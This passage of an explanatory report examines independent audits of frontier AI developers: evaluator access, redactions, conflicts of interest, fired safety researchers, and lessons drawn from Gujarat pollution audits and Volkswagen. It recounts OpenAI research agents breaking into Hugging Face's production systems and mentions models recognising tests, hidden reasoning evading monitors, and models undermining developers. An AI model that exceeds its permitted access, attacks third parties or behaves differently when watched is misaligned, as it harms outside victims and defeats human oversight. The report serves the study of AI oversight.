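In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but the November agreements provide less than that. OpenAI will give its four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) some of the internal resources that its researchers use, depending on the assessment. METR, for instance, is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this covers less than METR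 had proposed. OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The access may well be enough to answer the specific questions OpenAI has set each group, but it is much less useful for discovering problems that those questions don't cover.

### Trade secrets

The companies' most persistent objection is that evaluators could carry their secrets to a competitor. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations say that Anthropic and OpenAI both worried about this. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works with several companies may pass on knowledge without meaning to. For example, an evaluator who has watched a training method fail at one company might look doubtful when another proposes it. Even modest access to a model can reveal secrets,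 since researchers have shown how to infer details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by separating their teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to what only a small group within METR may see. The companies have also discussed banning evaluators from working at two labs at once, and having lab employees observe them. The ban seems reasonable for individuals, but there are too few evaluators for each organisation to work with only one company. Observers would do more damage, because employees are unlikely to tell an evaluator about a skipped test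 in front of a colleague from the legal department.

Secrets that bear directly on safety are a harder problem. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share such details when they really matter. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, monitors that rely on written reasoning would miss more, and an evaluator who didn't know about the change might overrate the monitors. One compromise is to let a single evaluator read the sensitive file on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and tell the rest of the team only what it implies for the risk.

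### Security

Outside access also gives hackers more ways in. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several developers' unreleased models would be an attractive target.

In May the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, published a plan for managing this risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers into seven categories:

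- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from what an evaluator can see
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended

Hurel and colleagues then rate how severe each danger is for six types of access, from querying the model to seeing its internals, its training data or the computing infrastructure. A developer can use the ratings to match its precautions to the access it gives. For example, an account that expires automatically on the last day of an audit prevents access from continuing too long, and costs almost nothing. They also assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both. Otherwise, each might assume that the other had closed the account.

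The report treats outside evaluation as essential and argues that poorly understood security risks lead developers to restrict access too much, even though Google supported the report and staff from AI developers took part in the workshops behind it. On this view, developers should usually respond to a security worry with a specific precaution rather than refuse access. Stronger tools, such as secure enclaves that let an evaluator test a model without being able to copy it, could eventually help, but Charnock and colleagues consider them too inefficient and burdensome to use reliably at scale.

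Precautions against theft can limit auditors' access to evidence. The escorts and on-site devices in the OpenAI pilot made theft harder, but they also meant that the researchers could look at the evidence only in the building.

### Too few auditors

Jacob Krell, who works in cybersecurity at Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab. He said large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some areas unreviewed.

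Anthropic's monitor analysed more than 1 billion decisions by AI agents in August. Six people each reading one a minute for 160 hours would get through 57,600, or about 0.006%. A random sample of that size is more than enough to estimate how often something common happens, because precision depends mostly on the sample's size and hardly at all on the share of the records it covers. But if one decision in a million were seriously harmful, there would be about 1,000 such decisions in the month, and the six people would have only a 6% chance of reading even one.

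More money will help. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Auditors can also narrow their work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, which tells them what to look for. But a developer is unlikely to make a claim about a danger it hasn't noticed, so evaluators also need some time to look for dangers that no claim covers. Developers have limited staff for audits too. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each audit and use standard terms to save time on negotiation.

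Auditors can also have AI agents read the records, but the agents make mistakes. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

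A person can check such an agent by rereading a random sample of the records it dismissed. If an agent dismisses 10,000 records and a person finds nothing important in 300 of them, at most about 1% of the dismissed records are important, at 95% confidence. That could still be 100 records, any of which could describe a serious incident. The auditor should therefore also test the agent with planted incidents, including a few disguised ones.

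## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who decides what is published

An auditor who sees every record a developer holds may still write a report that is too favourable, for example because she hopes the developer will hire her again next year. Her independence has four parts:

- selection, meaning who chooses her
- payment, meaning whose money she lives on
- other business ties, such as a consulting contract with the company she audits
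- publication, meaning who decides what the public may read

An auditor can be independent in some of these ways but not others. Suppose five honest evaluators would estimate the risk from a new model at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, because they weigh the same uncertain evidence differently. A developer that knows their earlier work can pick the one who will say 1%. Her estimate will be well below the average of 3%, even if she works for free and publishes her full report.

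Payment and business ties affect what the auditor has to gain. Reporting falsely that all is well pays off for her when:

p × V > q × L

Here p is the chance that an honest report would lose the auditor her client, V is the value to her of the client's future business, q is the chance that someone catches a false report, and L is what she would lose if they did. If p is 50%, V is $1 million, q is 2% and L is $5 million, a false report protects $500,000 of expected business at an expected cost of $100,000. If someone other than the client chooses and pays next year's auditor, p falls to zero and she gains nothing by lying. If the client still chooses, q would have to exceed 10% to deter her. A consulting contract with the same client increases V. Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately, but the same pressures can influence which doubts they follow up.

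### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, while the rest kept the existing one.

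Plants under the new arrangement no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, a separate team visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched that team's.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, like the English ambulance journeys recorded as taking just under eight minutes.

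Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements in the same period reported more truthfully at the plants where they were assigned at random and paid from the pool. So the improvement came from the rules, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

In a separate survey after the audits, factories under the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The change is modest, but the audits gave the factories no new equipment and the legal limits stayed the same. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

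The Gujarat result is unusually direct evidence that better verification can change outcomes. Plants got the new audits at random, so the difference in pollution probably came from the audits rather than from self-selection, which studies of Responsible Care could never fully rule out. The result may also explain why third-party certification had no detectable effect on accidents under Responsible Care, since the chemical companies presumably hired their own certifiers.

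The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. More checking alone may do little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes a related experiment in which the regulator inspected some plants twice as often, and compliance rose only slightly. They think the extra inspections were poorly targeted, because the regulator's staff were better than a random draw at guessing which plants were the extreme polluters.

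### How far the comparison with AI goes

Paying AI auditors for accuracy would work only for the parts of an audit that someone can repeat, such as counting the prohibited answers in a set of transcripts. Auditors in Gujarat measured pollution against a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement a few weeks later. If the two readings differed a lot, somebody had probably made a mistake or lied. But two honest evaluators of an AI company can disagree about whether a model would deceive people, and no instrument can settle the disagreement.

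The factories also had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator could shut them down. AI developers chose to invite most of their evaluators. An unfavourable report mainly damages their reputation, so better audits might make the reports more truthful without making the developers safer.

Random assignment would also be harder to arrange. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough qualified auditors to draw from, whereas only a few organisations can assess a frontier AI developer, and they specialise. A draw from all of them could assign a group that studies biological weapons to audit a monitoring system. A neutral body could instead draw at random among the two or three groups qualified for each question. Developers would object that this forces them to show trade secrets to people they did not choose, so they might need a right to reject a candidate for a stated reason,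 such as a recent job at a competitor.

These differences don't weaken the finding about incentives. The Gujarat auditors had a precise instrument and a clear legal limit, and most still reported what their clients wanted. An AI auditor has more room for judgement, which makes a favourable answer easier to justify and harder to catch.

### Accenture's two roles

In 2026 AI companies still chose their own evaluators. This worried some experts, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

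The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models to find flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

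Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for business use, Accenture, its parent company, would have to explain that finding to its own customers.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", and reports that it chose direct payment because the work was urgent. Urgency is a decent reason to pay an evaluator now, but a weaker reason to pay a business partner unless nobody else could have done the work. Accenture can offer staff and money on a scale that no nonprofit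 evaluator can. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which comes from the same consulting work that creates the conflict of interest.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

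Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business, but it is less clear whether it meets the one about payment. The letter objects only to payment that depends on the findings, and nobody has suggested that Accenture earns more for a good result. But if a developer can decline to renew the contract, later payments depend on the findings to some extent, whatever the contract says. Accenture would clearly fail the stricter test described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, under which an evaluator should, for example, hold no shares in the developer and receive no funding from it.

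### METR's free model use

METR refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models. According to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided free use for its "evaluations, research, and engineering".

METR has to run a developer's models to evaluate them, so free use for that purpose is hardly a favour. Free use for METR's other research and engineering is more like income, because METR would otherwise have to buy it or do without. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw this free use. METR could reduce that risk by publishing the yearly value of its free use and paying the normal price for everything except evaluations of that developer's own models.

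According to The Straits Times, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question METR's independence because of its personal ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This addresses payment, but not friendships or shared opinions, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. The usual remedy is to disclose the ties and use more than one evaluator, preferably including one with no such ties. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

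### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund similar to Gujarat's central pool. Leading developers would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. For companies investing between $19 billion and $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with what the largest American companies pay their financial auditors.

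Their cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They also worry about assessors who own shares in a developer or later take a job there. Many people with the right skills have worked at AI companies and can't sell their shares for some time, so a rule against owning any would exclude much of the talent. An assessor who had worked with one developer for a long time would have to rotate to another.

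The fund would address p in the formula above, since no single developer could drop an assessor who gave it a bad report. But the developers could still all dislike the same assessor. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with start-up money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If contributions stayed voluntary, the nonprofit would be under pressure to avoid tough audits, which might shrink next year's budget. A levy required by law would remove that pressure by making participation compulsory, as it was for the factories audited in Gujarat.

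### Who can stop or cut a report

An auditor whom nobody can bribe is of little use to the public if the developer can lock her report in a drawer. The terms of recent evaluations differ a great deal on this point:

| Evaluation | What the developer controls | What the evaluator can add |
|---|---|---|
| METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude | Everything, under nondisclosure agreements | Nothing |
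| Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio | Approval of the whole publication | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 | Edits to the text | METR approves the final version |
| METR's November 2026 assessment | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether the findings depend on it |
| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Redactions in narrowly defined categories | Public objections to the redactions |
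| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Requests to redact confidential information | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

METR's early agreements were the most restrictive. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found.

A developer's veto over publication distorts the public record even when every published report is honest. Suppose evaluators finish ten reports, six favourable and four unfavourable, and developers block three of the unfavourable ones. Six of the seven published reports (86%) are then favourable, compared with 60% of all the reports. An evaluator who knows about the veto may also soften a report to get it approved. Evaluators can partly remedy the problem by announcing each review when it starts, so that people notice if a report never appears.

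Mutual approval, as in METR's review of Opus 5.5, falls between a developer's veto over publication and an auditor's full freedom to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could edit the summary and METR had to approve the result. METR could therefore refuse wording it thought misleading. It matters more whether METR could have published its own version instead, because without that option a disagreement means nothing is published.

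A redaction right is a developer's contractual right to remove information from an outsider's report before publication. An unfavourable conclusion can still be published, but undisclosed redactions can mislead readers. Suppose a report lists ten pieces of evidence, six of them worrying, and the developer removes five of the worrying ones. Readers see one worrying fact and four reassuring ones, and if they don't know that anything is missing, they will wonder why the evaluator is so concerned. Readers who know that five items are missing, and that the conclusion depends on them, can at least give less weight to the evidence that remains.

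Even a careful reader cannot detect some redactions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, for example, METR drew on a version of Anthropic's February risk report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR had read these passages, so it could judge whether they changed the argument.

On October 14, 2026, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. The next day, Anthropic announced new terms for METR. Under them, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers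 could publish. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

The value of limiting Anthropic's redactions to certain categories depends on how narrow those categories are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. But CNA reports that METR can't see any of the three, which would leave little reason to redact them. Either UA.News merged two lists, or the categories are a safeguard in case METR comes across such information by accident. If Anthropic can redact only these three categories, it has given up a great deal of control over what METR publishes.

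OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research have a different weak point. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish that if it finds the gap in the logs, but if the logs are gone, it needs OpenAI's attestation. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and how this limits its conclusions. That is better than nothing, but readers would have to guess what OpenAI had declined to attest to.

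### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of letting a developer redact a report while leaving the evaluator free to describe the redactions. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to METR's posts in ETV Bharat, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version.

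According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, the material it reviewed included training and computing figures, benchmark results for unreleased models, headcounts, forecasts for a future model, and about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive even for METR, and certain topics were avoided in the interviews. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of what METR had seen, so the public has only the summary.

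uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's own explanation of the terms in German. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and could say whether they depended substantially on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it says that its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered. This is an improvement on METR's four-company report of May, where some details that supported key claims disappeared without a note.

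Readers still can't check some of the most important claims. METR said it had seen no convincing sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would slow Anthropic down within a year. It also said that its view had changed several times as it learned more, but the public version omits the analysis. Another researcher might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR admits that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

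METR still criticized Anthropic publicly, despite the redactions. It published only a week after its work at the company ended, and said the same day that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company with a veto might well have blocked that sentence, or delayed it until after its shares went on sale.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, is also the company's responsible scaling officer. Besides citing commercial harm, he argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing, but said he thought the company had made the right call. He also stressed that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions.

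The safety argument is plausible for redacting a description of a new training method, but less convincing for something like a chart of how productive each team thinks it is. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were of each kind, and Anthropic, which decided what to remove, had a commercial interest in removing more. An independent reader could check this without revealing any secrets by going through the 100 pages under a nondisclosure agreement, comparing each redaction with Anthropic's stated reason, and publishing only a count, such as "70 of 90 redactions fit the reason given". Anthropic would then have to defend the other 20 redactions or restore the text.

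### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also restrict what evaluators learn by making its employees afraid to talk to them. Three former OpenAI researchers accused the company of doing something similar in October 2026.

OpenAI had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of the month. All three worked on safety or alignment, and two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack. He says a manager told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had been warning for months that it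 was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni gives a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to revoke it afterwards.

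OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it referred to a thorough internal investigation and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their public letter. OpenAI told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

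Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public statements. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which also protects its account from scrutiny. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Korbak could have told METR something that he considered part of his job and OpenAI did not. It would help to see the policy in force at the time, the instructions OpenAI gave Korbak about METR, and a record of how it treated other employees who broke the same policy. That record could show whether OpenAI dismisses everyone for a first or second offence or only people who work with evaluators, which are different problems.

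Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who read about them would probably hesitate to volunteer information to an evaluator. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but it kept those ties and included METR in the agreements it signed on November 16. The fear among staff could last longer, and it would be hard to detect because evaluators don't know what employees have decided not to tell them.

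Developers can reduce the problem by writing down, before the work begins, what staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic's rule that its staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except on a few subjects, is easy to remember and hard to break by accident. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Such a channel should also be open to employees, who have more to lose than assessors do.

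### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

The Gujarat regulator didn't need to publish the auditors' raw data for the experiment to work. It had a legal limit, and a second reading showed whether the auditor had applied it honestly. In an essay published on September 25, 2026, Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators of AI companies are in a different position because there is no settled standard to audit against. Her argument runs roughly like this:

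1. An audit compares what a company does with a standard.
2. Nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control, or for deciding how much protection is enough.
3. So an evaluator's conclusion rests largely on her own scientific judgement.
4. Outsiders can assess that judgement only if they see the evidence behind it.
5. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can.

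She calls this evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects three benefits. First, developers would learn more from each other. Sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward, and system cards and risk reports are rarely detailed enough for another company to copy a safety method. Second, scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than a company's staff from going faster, so they might prefer a different balance between safety and speed. Third, people could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily distinguish a thorough investigation from a friendly chat, and developers can get away with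 hiring the friendliest evaluator.

A developer can safely pick the evaluator who will say 1% only if nobody sees how she reached that figure. If her evidence were public, the evaluators who would have said 4% and 5% could explain what they think she missed.

Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but omitted its code and the prompts it gave to the AI systems that helped with the analysis. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. METR acknowledged that the November assessment did not meet this standard.

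Her argument depends mostly on her second premise, which is truer of some questions than others. There is no agreed test for whether a model secretly wants to undermine its developer, but a competent auditor could confirm whether a company monitored every agent in August. Publishing all the evidence matters much less for the second kind of claim, provided the auditor is independent in the other three ways.

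### The case for confidential judgement

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as a full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon. McCandlish applies the same reasoning to methods that would speed up other developers. Anyone who wants AI development to slow down has some reason to agree with him.

Confidentiality can also give evaluators better access. METR described the internal data in the November assessment as unprecedented, and Anthropic shared them knowing that it could redact them. If every document an evaluator read might be published, company lawyers would check each one first, and staff would be more guarded in interviews. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but would accept them to get the report at all. A short conclusion based on excellent evidence may be more informative than everything the company was happy to release anyway, published in full.

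Confidential review makes much more sense when somebody with power over the company has the full report. Its defenders can also point to banking, which Anthropic cites as a model for its embedded evaluators. Bank examiners keep most of what they learn secret, and few people think they should publish a bank's loan files, but they work for a regulator that reads their findings and can order the bank to change. When METR finds something it may not publish, the main reader is Anthropic, which can ignore it. thezvi suggests a crude way to put the full report in front of somebody with power, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted text.

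Without a regulator, a developer could still show the full report to more people. Anthropic, for example, could give the 100 pages to three experts chosen by someone else, including one who doubted that AI was speeding up research at all. Each would sign a nondisclosure agreement and publish a single page with an estimate and a degree of confidence. If all three estimates were close to METR's figure, readers would have good reason to trust it. If one expert said 1.2 and another said 3, readers would learn that the evidence was much less clear than they might assume from a single number. Either way, Anthropic would not have made any of its methods public.

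## Evidence the developer does not control

Evidence is independent if its existence and content do not depend on the developer's consent. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not control what Hugging Face's systems recorded. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that those systems logged more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. If Anthropic let three experts read METR's full report, their review would not be independent in this sense, because they would still need Anthropic's permission and most of the evidence would still come from Anthropic's own records.

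### Six sources, from most to least independent

Few sources meet the definition completely. This table ranks six of them by how closely they do:

| Source | Can the developer prevent it? | Can the developer change what it contains? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from those harmed | Rarely, if they notice the harm | No |
| Suppliers' records, such as bills for electricity or computing | No, because suppliers need them to get paid | No, though a contract may keep them secret |
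| Tests of released models | Sometimes, by closing the tester's account | Sometimes, by changing the model between tests |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes, by frightening staff or limiting what they see | No |
| Records obtained by law | Not lawfully, once the duty to keep them applies | Often, because the developer usually wrote them |
| Incident databases | Only by keeping the incident out of the news | Only if the underlying reports came from the developer |

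The ranking measures only how independent the evidence is of the developer, so a high-ranking source may not be useful. An electricity bill is hard for a developer to falsify but provides little evidence about safety, while a developer's own incident log, obtained by a court, may provide a great deal.

Tests of released models are most independent when the developer publishes the weights, since the tester can keep a copy that nobody else can alter. If the developer offers the model only through its own service, the tester should use an ordinary customer account so that the developer can't give her special treatment. But outsiders can't test a model that the developer hasn't released, such as the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

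Incident databases come last because they mostly collect news reports. Entries based on a victim's account are fairly independent, unlike those based on a developer's press release. The number of entries also depends on what journalists find interesting, so it may rise simply because more of them are covering AI.

### When agreement between sources means something

Triangulation means checking the same claim against several sources. Agreement between two sources adds confidence only if they would not be wrong for the same reason.

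Suppose that an outsider thinks it equally likely that a developer did or did not have a serious incident last month. A source that misses 20% of real incidents, and never reports a false one, has reported nothing. The chance of an incident falls to:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17%

If a second source with the same error rate also reports nothing, and its errors are independent of the first source's, the chance falls to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 1), or about 4%. But if both sources rely on the same log and miss incidents only when that log is incomplete, the chance stays at 17%.

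News coverage often creates false agreement of this kind. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) give the same number of affected Australian agencies. Both articles are based on OpenAI's announcement, so if OpenAI overlooked a fifth agency, both would omit it.

A better example is how OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI writes in its August technical report that it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that an attacker had taken them, and it found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies collected this evidence from separate systems, so a single faulty log could not have produced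 the match.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, outsiders used independent evidence to expose a problem that official tests had missed, but they needed a regulator's help to resolve it.

American regulators tested cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory and measuring the exhaust. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use the results to argue for stricter rules in Europe.

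The engineers, Thompson and colleagues, reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed when tested on rollers at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road.

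Faulty equipment would probably have affected the BMW's results too, and two broken cars would probably have failed in the laboratory. So the cause of the high road emissions was probably some difference between driving on the road and running on the laboratory's rollers, but the engineers couldn't tell whether Volkswagen had cheated or just designed its pollution controls badly.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars to update their software. The California regulator tested the updated cars in 2015 and found their emissions were still too high. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's next diesel models until the company explained the excess emissions. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's later guilty plea, an employee told the California regulator in August 2015, against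 his managers' instructions, that the cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted this on September 3. Its software recognised laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests.

Volkswagen's admission came about 16 months after the discrepancy was published. Outsiders found the discrepancy without Volkswagen's help, but the company explained it only after regulators withheld something it needed. Reading the company's files might not have been enough, since some employees destroyed documents once they expected an investigation.

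An evaluator of AI could copy the method by comparing how often a model misbehaves in its developer's tests with how often it does so for ordinary customers, then doing the same for a competitor's model. If only one model showed a large gap, that would need explaining, but it wouldn't prove fraud, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. The method also needs a product that outsiders can get hold of, as anyone could by renting a Passat.

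### The Hugging Face breach

Both companies published accounts of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders can compare them. These are the main dates, mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

- June 27: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in its research environment. The on-call staff advise that the evaluation does not need to stop.
- July 5: After another alert, OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of an internal software service, and takes the service offline. Cyber evaluations resume on July 7.
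- July 11–13: Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face announces the attack. It has told law enforcement, but does not know whose model was responsible.
- July 17: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- July 19: An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to the agents.
- July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face.
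- July 21: OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert that led OpenAI to the agents. By then, nine days after the break-in began, Hugging Face had already found, stopped and announced the attack. A stronger response to the alerts of June 27 or July 5 might have prevented the attack, though both came before the break-in and so weren't evidence of it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

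OpenAI's first public account, published on July 21, could easily have led readers to believe that OpenAI had itself detected the attack on Hugging Face. The post described the attack and added that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). The technical report shows that the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and that nothing linked it to Hugging Face at the time.

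At first, outsiders couldn't calculate the delay. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27, while OpenAI provided seven bullet points, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

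Independent evidence, such as a victim's account, can also be wrong. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and which third parties were involved. Hugging Face's errors are still unlikely to be the same as OpenAI's.

Some of the dates still come only from OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a presentation in which OpenAI put its first contact with Hugging Face on July 16, a day earlier than in its technical report. Hugging Face could settle this by checking its inbox, but nobody outside OpenAI has a similar record of the June 27 alert. METR and Redwood Research published an analysis in August, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July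 7 to July 13. That period leaves out the earlier alerts and everything OpenAI did after it discovered the agents.

### The Australian Medicare portal

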